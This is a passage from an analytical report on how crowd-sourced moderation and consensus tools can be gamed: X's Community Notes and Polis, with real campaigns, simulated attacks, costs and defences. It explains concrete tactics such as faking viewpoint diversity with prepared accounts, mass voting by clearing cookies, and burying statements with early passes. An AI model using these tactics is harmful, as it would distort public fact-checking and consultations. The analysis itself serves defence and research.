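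The open records allow a better test. An investigator could delete the ratings that arrived in the hour after an appeal, rerun X's published algorithm and see whether the note would have kept its status. Officials in Elbląg could not do this with their forged ballots. The test would still be imperfect, because some people who rated the note in that hour would have done so anyway, and a note that stayed up longer would have attracted other ratings.

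ISD also searched data from March 2024 to March 2025 for foreign influence operations and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation. It did find dozens of references to Kremlin-affiliated websites in notes with helpful status, but a contributor can cite such a site without working for Russia. Although the data include the British election, a search for foreign operations could easily miss five accounts supporting a domestic party, so ISD's result does not contradict Indicator's. ISD also found limited evidence for claims by right-leaning users that left-leaning communities are trying to bias the system.

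### What contributors report

Contributors who have spoken publicly mostly describe notes that never appear. Zach Lewis, a software engineer who joined after friends fell for false claims about COVID-19, told CJR that he was now seeing a similar wave of misinformation about the measles vaccine. A former contributor from Norway said he liked the idea behind the system but not its execution. The reporters found appeals for coordinated votes by searching Telegram, but neither contributor described being asked to join one.

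Contributors in India left more direct evidence of conflict. Indicator cites a report by the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts about a post that falsely accused Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Congress party, of calling all Hindus violent. Some contributors insisted that no note was needed, and nine days later the post still had no visible correction. The five British accounts made the same argument, but the report does not establish that the Indian contributors worked together.

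In 2026, Community Notes reviewers deadlocked over a false rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. There was no sign that anyone had organised the deadlock. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, Renée DiResta called it alarming that human reviewers could not reach consensus on the rumour. DiResta is a Community Notes contributor and has since built an AI tool that writes notes on election rumours. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she recalls that California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the Los Angeles claims. People and AI tools both submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. She has learned from her own tool that an accurate, neutrally worded correction may still not be published.

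*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 midterm elections, the news-rating company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined on X. This figure does not by itself show suppression, because a note can fail without receiving any hostile ratings. Purnell explains that the software holds back notes whose support comes mainly from one side, even when most of their ratings are positive. Many others receive too few ratings.

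### Elon Musk's claims of gaming

X's owner, Elon Musk, has alleged manipulation on a much larger scale. On 20 February 2025, he wrote that Community Notes was "increasingly being gamed by governments & legacy media" and that he was working to fix it. Fortune (2025) and CJR reported that he offered no evidence. He was responding to notes about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, including one that gave Zelensky's approval rating as 57%.

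Musk quoted a post that attacked the poll behind this figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025). The post argued that the polling institute was too close to the Ukrainian government and received American government funding. That could be a reason to distrust the poll, but it doesn't show whether anyone manipulated the ratings. Contributors may have rated the note helpful because they trusted the poll.

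Musk had made a similar accusation before. Techdirt's *Community Notes Is Great Until It Challenges Elon* reports that he blamed "state actors" when a note contradicted one of his posts. Yet in December 2024 he wrote that the code and data were open and any manipulation would show up "like a neon sore thumb", according to Wikipedia's article on Community Notes.

If he was right about that, he could have named the suspicious accounts in February and let others check them. X may have had private evidence, such as shared network addresses, but it published none. ISD's search covered the months before his accusation and did not find effective foreign manipulation. But the "sore thumb" claim was too optimistic, since the five British accounts went unreported for more than a year after the election, although all their notes and ratings were available to download.

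### Meta and TikTok

The midterms were also the first nationwide American vote since Meta replaced its professional US fact-checkers with a similar system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed the notes that appeared. Displayed notes can show what contributors wrote, but not whether a group voted together to hide other notes.

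Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that it analyses patterns in contributors' behaviour and interactions and had so far detected no coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, explains that the Board could not check this because Meta had supplied only summary figures, in confidence, though Meta planned to release data comparable to X's. The Board was also concerned that a displayed note stays open to new ratings for two weeks, which gives an organised group time to vote it down.

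The Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks when it first expands the system abroad. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it would consider the Board's criteria, but it did not commit to excluding any country.

As of December 2025, TikTok had not published its contributors' ratings either, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. Indicator found the five British accounts by searching such ratings. Without them, outsiders would have had little chance of finding a similar group on Facebook or TikTok.

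## Simulated attacks on the Community Notes algorithm

X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so researchers can attack a copy of the system and measure how easily a careful group could mislead it. Their experiments show that someone who controls several accounts can exploit a rule designed to reward agreement between opponents by making those accounts look like opponents.

### How the algorithm scores a note

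The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then fits this formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The Community Notes algorithm predicts each rating by adding an overall mean, the rater's leniency, the note's quality, and the product of the rater's and note's viewpoints. The overall mean is the same for every rating, and leniency is high for people who call most notes helpful. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, and their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The algorithm has no labels for who is liberal or conservative. It fits all the numbers to make the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, and which side ends up positive is arbitrary. Quality is the support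 for a note that leniency and viewpoint cannot explain, which is not the same as accuracy. X normally displays a note only if its quality is above 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean and everyone's leniency are both 0.17, which are typical values, and that every rater has a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5. Three notes receive these ratings:

| Helpful ratings from the +0.5 side | Helpful ratings from the −0.5 side | Share helpful | Quality |
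|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0.16 |
| 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 85% | 0.51 |

The note with 95% support fails. If its viewpoint is 1 and its quality is 0.16, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.16 + 0.5 = 1 for each supporter and 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.16 − 0.5 = 0 for each opponent. These predictions match every rating, whether the note has 50 supporters or 950, so the extra 900 don't raise its quality. The note with 85% support passes because most of the other side liked it too, which viewpoint cannot explain.

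Under X's original rule, which applied until 28 February 2022, a note needed only 84% helpful ratings (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*), so the note with 95% support would have passed.

The real calculation also includes penalties that pull the fitted numbers towards zero. They would change the results in the table only slightly, but they matter more when only one side has rated a note, because many combinations of quality and viewpoint then fit the ratings equally well. The penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03), according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, so the software attributes most one-sided praise to viewpoint. With these weights, unanimous praise from raters at +0.5 cannot lift a note's quality above about 0.29, however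 many of them rate it.

Raters near the middle have much more influence. If the same praise came from people at +0.2, the quality could reach 0.55. New raters can have this influence too, because the penalties keep their viewpoints close to zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the algorithm therefore treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a position. X ignores people with fewer than ten ratings, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

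### How a group could fake disagreement

In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with Coleman and other colleagues, Jay Baxter, an engineer at X who helped design the system, called the algorithm "naturally manipulation resistant", even though its code is public. He argued that people have a reason to rate honestly because their ratings help decide which notes X displays.

Baxter later co-authored the study by Selvam and colleagues, which found a way around this defence. The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so anyone who controls an account's ratings also controls its apparent viewpoint. Baxter's argument about incentives doesn't help much here, because an attacker may not care about the notes an account rates while building its history.

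The attack has two stages. The attacker first gives several accounts different rating histories, so that some appear to be on one side and some on the other. Then all of them rate the target note helpful, and the algorithm treats this as agreement between people who usually disagree. To test the first stage, the researchers simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, aiming to spread the accounts' viewpoint scores evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. X's algorithm gave the accounts scores from about −0.4 to +0.4.

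The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift a note above the 0.40 threshold. They used X's public data up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. From these, they included only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could push over the threshold.

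| Quality before the attack | Attackers between −0.4 and +0.4 | Attackers between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure, 10.7% in the lower half, assumes that attackers can reach any viewpoint found among real users. The simulated accounts reached only about ±0.4, so the figure for that range, 7.0%, is the better estimate of what the study demonstrated.

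Most of the vulnerable notes in the lower half ranked above the lowest quarter. Overall, 10.7% of the lower half were vulnerable but only 1.0% of the lowest quarter, which implies a rate of about 20% in the second-lowest quarter. None of the notes that the algorithm had already scored as unhelpful could pass with so few ratings. The attack therefore works best on mediocre or divisive notes. The 31.6% figure is less worrying than it looks because it includes notes just short of the threshold, some of which probably deserved to appear.

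The same method can remove a note. Selvam and colleagues found that a few hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold, though X sometimes keeps a note up until its quality score falls below 0.39.

The researchers did all of this in simulation, not on the live site. Four of the seven authors, including Baxter, work on Community Notes at xAI, X's sister company, and the lead author is a former intern there. The finding is more credible because their employer had little to gain from publicising a weakness. Their favourable account of X's safeguards deserves more caution, since the study tested only the core formula and does not report how often the attack would succeed with the safeguards on.

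### When a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score

The study also found that rating a note "Not Helpful" can occasionally increase its quality. To see why, imagine a graph with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings, adjusted for leniency and the overall mean, up the side. Scoring a note amounts to drawing the straight line that best fits these points. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at a rater viewpoint of zero is the note's quality.

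Suppose fifty people at −0.5 all rate a note helpful. With the penalties described above, its quality is about 0.27. If someone at −1 then rates it not helpful, its quality rises to about 0.32. The ratings are now low at −1 and high at −0.5, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards more steeply and is higher at zero. A helpful rating from the same person would have raised the quality only to 0.28.

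In effect, the formula extends a trend on one side across the middle. If a note is less popular with extreme members of a group than with moderate ones, the line predicts that it will be more popular still with people outside the group, even though none of them has rated it. This can happen only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out on that side. A few ratings from the other side would usually stabilize the line. Selvam and colleagues call the property arguably undesirable, and it probably matters less as a practical tactic than as a sign of how little information the formula has about notes rated by only one side.

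### Why the estimated cost is so low

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50. Ten accounts each need a phone number, at about $3 a month, for a total of $30. Ten ratings at ten seconds each, paid at California's minimum wage, add 50 cents. The computing needed to analyse X's public data costs almost nothing.

This estimate leaves out the work of establishing each account's viewpoint, which took 100 ratings per account in the simulation. At five cents a rating, doing that by hand for ten accounts would add $50, bringing the cost of attacking the first note to about $80. Accounts must also be at least six months old, which adds a delay, but the same accounts could then attack further notes for very little money. Even several times $80 would be a small expense for a political campaign or a company with a damaging note on its posts.

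The estimate is most useful for showing that almost all of the cost comes from the number of accounts, so making each rating slightly harder to submit would barely affect an attacker. Other researchers have divided the cost of attacks on AI leaderboards in a similar way.

### What happens when many raters are dishonest

Real notes have no agreed true quality, so the algorithm's error rate is hard to measure. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues, mostly at Indiana University, avoided this problem by simulating the notes and raters. They assigned each note a quality and a viewpoint, and each rater a leniency and a viewpoint. The simulated raters followed X's formula with some randomness added, and the researchers adjusted the settings until about 60% of ratings were "helpful" and 37% "not helpful", as on X. Each simulated dataset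 had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with a realistic mix of busy and occasional raters. The researchers then ran X's algorithm on the data and compared its decisions with the assigned values.

In a preliminary test in which 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm displayed all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. With the realistic datasets, which averaged 92 ratings per note, it failed to display roughly 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. That share rose above 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. The two tests also differed in other settings, but having fewer ratings per note is probably the main reason the algorithm did worse on the realistic datasets.

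Some of these errors were minor. In the basic scenario without dishonest raters, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. The algorithm often chose wrongly between notes close to the threshold, but it did not display many bad ones.

Next, the researchers simulated dishonest raters who consistently marked down any note they thought was good. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, the algorithm displayed only unhelpful notes. The raters did not need to coordinate to have this effect.

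A group that marked down only one side's helpful notes had to be larger, at about 20% of raters, to hide all of them, probably because its members rated the other side's notes honestly and so distorted the ratings less overall. But its effect was more selective, cutting the share of the targeted side's notes on display from around 20% to 1% while hardly affecting the other side's. If honest raters were already polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, a smaller group of between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on the combination, could hide 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

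X has a filter meant to catch such people, which removes raters whose ratings match the algorithm's decisions less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked well against uncoordinated dishonest raters while they were rare, but once they made up about 12% of all raters, they changed the algorithm's decisions and so appeared reliable. Against the coordinated group, most of the people it removed were honest. Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* quotes one of the researchers, Alexander Stewart, as saying that the algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias".

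The size of these effects depends on the simulated population. The simulated raters differed along only one dimension, while real raters may disagree along several at once. Truong and colleagues argue that this made their test an easy one, since their raters behaved exactly as X's formula assumes. The researchers also counted a note as displayed if it passed two basic thresholds, on quality and on viewpoint, so their results leave out some of X's later checks.

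### Why the two studies give such different numbers

| | Selvam and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | Real ratings from X | Simulated ratings |
| Attackers | Fewer than ten added ratings on one note | 5–20% of all raters |
| Main aim of attack | Display a weak note | Hide good notes |
| True quality of notes | Unknown | Known |

An attack by ten accounts is plausible, even though 5% of X's 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 people. The simulation distributed the dishonest raters' ratings across notes at random, just like everyone else's. With an average of 92 ratings per note, a group of 5% would supply about five of them, and a group of 20% about 18. A real group could deliver the same number of hostile ratings with a few accounts by concentrating on the notes it cared about, as the five accounts in the 2024 British election apparently tried to do.

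The comparison is rough because a large group also distorts the algorithm's estimates for other users, while a small group has to choose its accounts' viewpoints carefully. Still, both studies suggest that the number of dishonest ratings on a note matters more than the attackers' share of all users. A small number can be enough because most notes receive few ratings.

Selvam and colleagues used real ratings, so their results are better evidence of how close actual notes are to the threshold, but they cannot show whether a note deserved to pass. The fully simulated study can measure mistakes, but its percentages are less reliable as predictions for X. Goyal and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding simulated attacks to 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. They also found that coordinated raters could shift the scores of notes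 from the opposing side.

None of these simulations models how honest people would respond. Notes attract more ratings once they are visible, so ten dishonest ratings might get a weak note displayed briefly but not keep it displayed.

Raters may also adapt to the algorithm. Bertani and colleagues compared contributors before and after X adopted the bridging algorithm in 2022, and found that raters became less neatly divided into two camps even though negative ratings became more common. One explanation they suggest is that contributors had to build a record of ratings that matched the eventual outcome before they could write notes, and "Not Helpful" is an easy choice when a note has an obvious flaw. Other changes at X may also have contributed. If the algorithm influences ordinary raters, a simulation that gives them fixed habits could overestimate or underestimate how well an attack would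 work.

### Detecting linked accounts and requiring support from both sides

X has added several checks around the core formula, including one that looks for accounts whose ratings are too closely correlated. In May 2025, Social Media Today reported that X had extended this check to coordination between note writers and raters. X said that when it detects abnormal correlations, it stops those ratings from helping a note reach helpful status.

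This check is well suited to catching accounts that attack many notes together, since each new target makes the pattern clearer. It is much less likely to catch ten accounts that cooperate once. A stricter check would catch more of them, but it would also discard ratings from honest people who share interests and opinions. Some such mistakes are probably unavoidable, because X does not have to prove coordination before ignoring a rating.

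X also requires at least four helpful ratings from people on each side, and sometimes more. This prevents the formula from displaying a note based only on a prediction of how the other side would rate it, including in the odd case where a "Not Helpful" rating raises the score. The requirement does little against fake diversity, because an attacker who has prepared accounts on both sides can easily supply four ratings from each. It may also delay or block honest notes on subjects that interest mainly one side.

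Another check recalculates a note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note must collect more ratings. This limits the influence of a few obsessive users and of heavily used fake accounts, but an attacker can avoid it by using each account less often. The check may also delay notes that are popular with X's most dedicated volunteers.

As a safeguard, rules that X updated in March 2025 make every note that qualifies as helpful wait at least 30 minutes so that more people can rate it. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. The model uses data on sudden bursts of ratings and on how people have rated other notes on the same post. X set the model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that ultimately kept their helpful status, so it can still delay many good notes.

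A three-hour delay is substantial because half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours, according to research cited by Bertani and colleagues. But the average displayed note already appears 26 hours after the post, so the delay matters most for the fastest notes, which could otherwise have reached people while the post was still spreading.

### Why asking a random sample raises the cost

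Selvam and colleagues think the most promising safeguard is to limit attackers' ability to choose which notes they rate. Contributors can rate any note, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". X now recalculates a note's quality using only the ratings it asked for. If the new result differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not display the note.

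Suppose X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. An attacker who needs ten of her accounts in the sample would have to control about 1,000 to get ten on average. At $3 each, the phone numbers would cost $3,000 a month, instead of $30 for ten accounts. She would still have only a slightly better than even chance of getting at least ten into the sample. For a 95% chance, she would need about 1,570 accounts.

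The 1% figure is an illustration, and the study does not report what share of contributors X actually asks. The hundredfold increase applies only to an attack on a single note. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could expect about ten of them to be in the sample for each note, so she could spread their cost over many notes. But she would have to pay for the accounts in advance, and reusing them would give X more chances to notice that they agree too often.

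Sampling keeps the system open, because people outside the sample can still rate the note. Its main drawback is that X needs enough of the people it asks to reply. If few do, X must either wait for more replies or accept an unreliable recalculated score. An attacker would also answer every request, while many honest contributors would ignore theirs, so fake accounts could make up a larger share of the replies than of the people X asked.

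### Defences with a higher price

X could make accounts more expensive by requiring stronger proof of identity, but this would exclude some honest people and weaken the anonymity that protects contributors from retaliation. It could raise the threshold of 0.40 or require more ratings, but this would also delay or hide good notes. CAPTCHAs would slow down ordinary raters and add almost nothing to an attacker's costs.

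Withholding the data would make it harder to work out where the algorithm places an account, but it would also end most outside scrutiny, including studies like these. Selvam and colleagues reject this option because it would reduce X's commitment to transparency.

Using more than one dimension for viewpoints might make fake diversity harder to produce. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses a single dimension "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking random patterns for real ones) and that X expects to add more as its data grow. But the extra dimensions could represent something trivial. A note might then earn credit for uniting people who like jokes with people who prefer a serious tone, even if they all share the same politics.

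X's formula adjusts for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings followed the estimated quality of notes, and less to those whose ratings seem unrelated to it. In their tests on real ratings, simulated attacks moved the targeted notes' scores much less under this method. It also needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes, so it may offer better protection without slowing the system.

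The proposal is vulnerable because it estimates note quality and rater reliability from the same ratings. A patient attacker could rate hundreds of uncontroversial notes sensibly, earn a high weight, and then use it on the few notes she cares about. The proposal should work best against people who are careless or consistently dishonest, and it would be useful to test it against accounts that first build a good reputation.

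Many of these defences can stop X from displaying a note whose support looks suspicious, but they cannot restore a good note that hostile ratings have hidden. One of X's rules could even help someone hide a note. If many raters complain of a problem such as unreliable sources, X raises the quality score the note needs from 0.40 to 0.50. The best-documented campaigns against Community Notes have tried to remove notes. Sampling would work better against them if X also used it to restore notes that the sampled raters had found helpful.

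## Organisers' accounts and voting records from Polis

Very little gaming of Polis is on record. Airbnb asked its members in Taiwan for support in one consultation, critics have complained about moderators, and a researcher discarded two sets of votes as suspect. Apparently no one has published evidence that fake accounts or an organised group changed a Polis result. But the design leaves several ways to do this, and few people have checked whether it has happened.

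For *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff gathered voting records from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 in detail. Gelauff removed two of the 271 because of "vote-integrity concerns" but did not explain what was wrong with them. Two in 271 is not a usable estimate of how often people game Polis, partly because organisers choose whether to publish their data and may withhold embarrassing conversations.

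### How one person can vote many times

Unless the organiser requires a login, Polis recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who clears their cookies can vote again as a new participant. The developers of a rival platform warn in *What we think about Polis* that people could also use several devices, or VPNs, which disguise a user's network address. They think Polis is therefore suitable only for trusted communities that are sent a link. As competitors, they have a reason to stress this weak identification, but Gelauff describes it too.

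Polis leaves out anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes, unless that person has answered every statement. This rule is only a small obstacle to someone posing as many participants. In Gelauff's data, first sessions had a median of 28 votes and a median length of about four minutes, or roughly nine seconds a vote. At that speed, one person could create forty participants with seven votes each in about forty minutes.

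### Creating or blocking a consensus

The consensus score multiplies agreement across groups, so extra votes from a group that already likes a statement barely raise its score. This defeats the simplest kind of mobilization. A more careful attacker would get her accounts placed in the group that dislikes the statement by voting as that group does on everything else.

The median conversation in Gelauff's data had about 79 votes per statement, which would be about 40 from each of two equal groups. Suppose four of the 40 voters in the hostile group agree with a statement. Polis estimates a group's agreement as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), or 12% here. If 40 fake accounts join that group and all agree, the estimate rises to 55%. With 90% agreement in the other group, the consensus score rises from 0.11 to 0.49. Attackers can fake diversity on Community Notes similarly.

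Blocking a consensus may take fewer accounts, because the score gives every group the same weight regardless of size. A statement that two groups each support at 90% scores 0.81. If a bloc of accounts forms a third group with only 5% agreement, the score falls to 0.04. The same rule protects real minorities from being outvoted, so ignoring small groups would remove one of Polis's main attractions.

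It is unclear how many accounts would be enough to form a group. Polis picks the number of groups that separates people most clearly. According to Small and colleagues, a new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it. This should filter out a brief disturbance, but not a bloc whose votes stay in the data.

Even honest votes do not always produce a stable number of groups. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got the reported number in only 70, with more groups in 33 and fewer in nine. Neither number is necessarily correct, but if the order of honest votes can change the result, well-timed dishonest votes may also be able to change it.

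A direct test would add artificial voters to the open records and count how many it takes to create a group or remove a consensus. No such test appears to have been published, and Gelauff found no earlier study of Polis results at scale.

### Burying a statement or flooding the conversation

Polis chooses which statement each participant sees next. This makes brigading harder than on Community Notes, where a Telegram channel can send its subscribers straight to one note. A Polis participant may have to vote on many other statements before the target appears. But at nine seconds a vote, a determined person could get through all 128 statements in the median conversation in about 20 minutes.

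The choice is random, but the software gives some statements better odds. Each statement's weight is

[agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2<sup>−votes/5</sup>)]²

Extremity measures how strongly the statement separates people on the opinion map, and the last factor favours new statements. Gelauff points out that a few early passes can make a statement very hard to find. The formula shows how large this effect is, and the table compares statements of equal extremity with one that has 20 evenly divided votes.

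| Votes so far | Relative chance of being shown |
|---|---|
| 10 agree, 10 disagree | 1 |
| None | 9.9 |
| 5 agree | 26 |
| 5 disagree | 0.73 |
| 5 pass | 0.02 |

Five passes therefore do far more damage to a new statement than five disagreements. If the first five accounts to reach it all pass, they could hide it from most later participants, and their votes would look like those of people with no opinion. This tactic would not have worked before January 2018, or between March 2025 and July 2026, when a bug made Polis show all statements with equal probability.

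The bonus for new statements also helps anyone who wants to flood a conversation. If someone adds 20 statements to a conversation with 100 existing ones, each with 20 evenly divided votes, about two-thirds of the statements shown next will be new. The bonus shrinks as the new statements collect votes, and unpopular ones are soon shown rarely, but by then they have used up some of the participants' limited patience. Twenty wordings of the same question can also make that question count too heavily when the software draws its map. *Scale*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that develops Polis, names the number of comments as the method's tightest limit.

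Polis doesn't let users reply to statements, which prevents long quarrels. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped build the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan and later became digital minister, told MIT Technology Review that without a reply button people stop wasting time on divisive statements. The magazine reports that participants instead try to write statements that will win votes from both sides. This can produce compromises, but it also rewards vague wording, because people agree more easily on "fair regulation" than on any particular regulation.

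### What moderators can do

A moderator can stop a flood by rejecting duplicates, but can also use the same power to remove an inconvenient opinion. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45% of submitted statements, although the typical conversation had a much lower rate. Polis does not tell participants what happened to their statements, and the published files do not record when a moderator accepted or rejected one.

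Some evidence suggests that most rejections are not political. Gelauff compared rejected statements that had received at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because more people had passed on them. Moderators who wanted to suppress popular opinions would probably have produced the opposite pattern. But the comparison leaves out statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted, and a few organisers could easily be biased without it showing in the average.

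The largest conversation in Gelauff's data took place in 2018, when the German left-wing movement Aufstehen used Polis to ask its supporters what it should stand for. Gleiss (2018), in *“Aufstehen”-Initiative goes to town*, objected that the movement's central office had sorted the statements, removed some and supplied others, without revealing who made these decisions. Gleiss was a critic of the movement and did not identify a statement that the office had removed unfairly. Still, an organisation that asks its supporters to write its programme has an interest in which proposals they see.

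### The Uber consultation

Uber and the taxi companies both had a lot to gain from the 2015 consultation in Taiwan. According to Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016), the government agreed to act on points of consensus or explain why it could not. The published accounts do not confirm that Uber itself called on its drivers or customers to take part.

Moats and Tseng followed the votes day by day in *Sorting a Public?*. The software found four opinion groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. The final two groups roughly corresponded to supporters and opponents of Uber. This change is not evidence of a campaign, because it could have had many causes. People were still joining, and new statements were still appearing.

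The timing of the statements is more suggestive. Moats and Tseng's tables include four statements critical of Uber that arrived within 18 seconds on 15 July. Nobody types that fast, so someone had probably prepared the text. Another eleven arrived within 49 minutes the next day, all criticising Uber, blaming the government for tolerating it or demanding stricter rules. Judging by the translations, seven of the ten statements that Small and colleagues list as typical of the anti-Uber group came from these two bursts.

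A taxi company or a single annoyed driver could have organised this. The moderator may also have entered some of the statements, taking them from earlier discussions or rewording what participants had written. Early statements have an advantage whoever wrote them, because more people have a chance to vote on them.

The moderator's role is clearer in one case from the second day, when the moderator deleted four comments, possibly because they were too long. Most of them attacked the government for letting Uber operate illegally. A shorter statement then appeared, demanding that the government shut Uber down and adding that citizens did not need to give their opinions. Moats and Tseng think the moderator probably wrote it. It ended with more negative votes than any other statement, yet it seems to be the first on Small and colleagues' list for the anti-Uber group. If so, the moderator's wording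 helped define the group's position, and the original commenters might have made their case more persuasively.

The Uber records appear to contradict Barry's claim that switching to Polis made volunteer moderators unnecessary while participants were setting the agenda. It is not unusual for organisers to rewrite participants' statements in other conversations either. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements organisers added during a conversation closely resembled something a participant had written earlier, compared with 0.2% that resembled something written later.

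### Airbnb's email to its members

vTaiwan's consultation on Airbnb is a better documented case of a company mobilising its members. In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, Tang recalled that Airbnb emailed all its members in Taiwan, asking them to show their support on the platform. Tang also said that Airbnb or its sympathisers had edited Wikipedia articles that the organisers planned to use for background, but Tang had no proof that an employee was involved.

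The email does not seem to have had the effect Airbnb wanted. According to Tang, people who had used Airbnb split into three groups. One wanted the company to comply with certain laws, another wanted landlords to have duties, and the third wanted guarantees of quality and a ban on disguised hotels. Only a minority thought the government should stay out.

This outcome is plausible because Airbnb's members include guests as well as hosts, and a request to "support Airbnb" does not tell them how to vote on dozens of separate statements. A list of statements to agree with might have worked better. But Tang was an organiser with an interest in the platform's success, and the talk does not include how many members received the email, how many voted or what the groups looked like beforehand. The members may have shifted the result in Airbnb's favour without giving it everything it wanted.

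### The developers' answer

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that the software can be gamed in several ways, and that many would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". The developers decline to list the methods because doing so could speed up an arms race. They say gaming is not a concern for most organisations, and offer large ones advice on logins, defences against bots and analysing the votes afterwards.

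They are probably right about crude attacks. The published files include the time of every vote, so fifty participants who arrive together and vote identically should stand out. An attacker who spreads the accounts over a week and varies their votes would be much harder to find, especially since the files Gelauff describes do not include network addresses. Someone also has to check the records, and the organisers, who are often best placed to do it, may not know what to look for. Keeping the methods secret does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can read the open-source code, but it leaves organisers without a checklist.

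The developers also argue that a large turnout from one camp is "extremely valuable" and is not gaming. Organisers may know less about that camp than they think. For example, about 30% of participants in the conversation held by Aufstehen, a left-wing movement, formed a group that Gleiss summarised as "Germany first". They may have been genuine supporters whose views surprised the leadership, or outsiders who had joined to influence the conversation. Gleiss did not allege infiltration, and dismissing the group as an attack would have made it easy to ignore.

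The argument is weaker when organisers present the result as a consensus. Polis always looks for at least two groups, even if everyone comes from the same camp. If only Airbnb's customers had taken part, the software would still have divided them into groups and looked for common ground. Organisers could then have reported agreement across groups even though no hotel owners or neighbours had taken part.

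The organisers' note on the Uber consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants that the system was not a head count and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. The note describes the visualisation more accurately than the calculation, in which each of those people still affects where the software draws the groups and how much agreement it measures within them.

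A representative sample recruited by invitation would prevent most of these problems but would exclude everyone else. Gelauff notes that Anthropic used Polis with a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. There seems to be no public account of an organiser adopting such a sample, or identity checks, because of an attack.

### Why there are so few reported cases

Low stakes are part of the explanation, because many conversations only advise an organisation that can ignore the result. But the stakes were high for Uber and Airbnb, and people sometimes manipulate surveys that decide nothing. DUZ's *Gekaperte Umfragen* describes an open German survey about the coronavirus in 2020. Within a week, the share of respondents who said their risk of serious illness would fall rose from around 10% to about 80%. The researchers closed the survey after a Twitter user alerted them to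 a group that was apparently coordinating its answers.

The design may also discourage some people from organising supporters to vote, because nobody knows which statements those supporters will see and a one-sided crowd gains little from the consensus score. It would not stop someone willing to spend an hour creating accounts.

Lack of scrutiny is probably the most important reason. Gelauff notes that there is no public index of Polis conversations. Connor (2026) found in *Computing consensus* that media coverage was largely favourable, and that apart from one Dutch organiser, no public critics questioned whether Polis really produces consensus. Unlike on Community Notes, investigators also cannot delete suspicious votes and rerun the official calculation. Gelauff could not reproduce Polis's reported groups from the published votes, because the files omit earlier calculations that the groups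 depend on.

Researchers could still search the open voting records for participants who arrived together and voted alike, then compare how everyone else is grouped with and without them. If the main groups and points of agreement remained in most conversations, that would be better evidence that Polis resists manipulation than the current lack of complaints.

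## Predictions for AI rater pools and models of strategic raters

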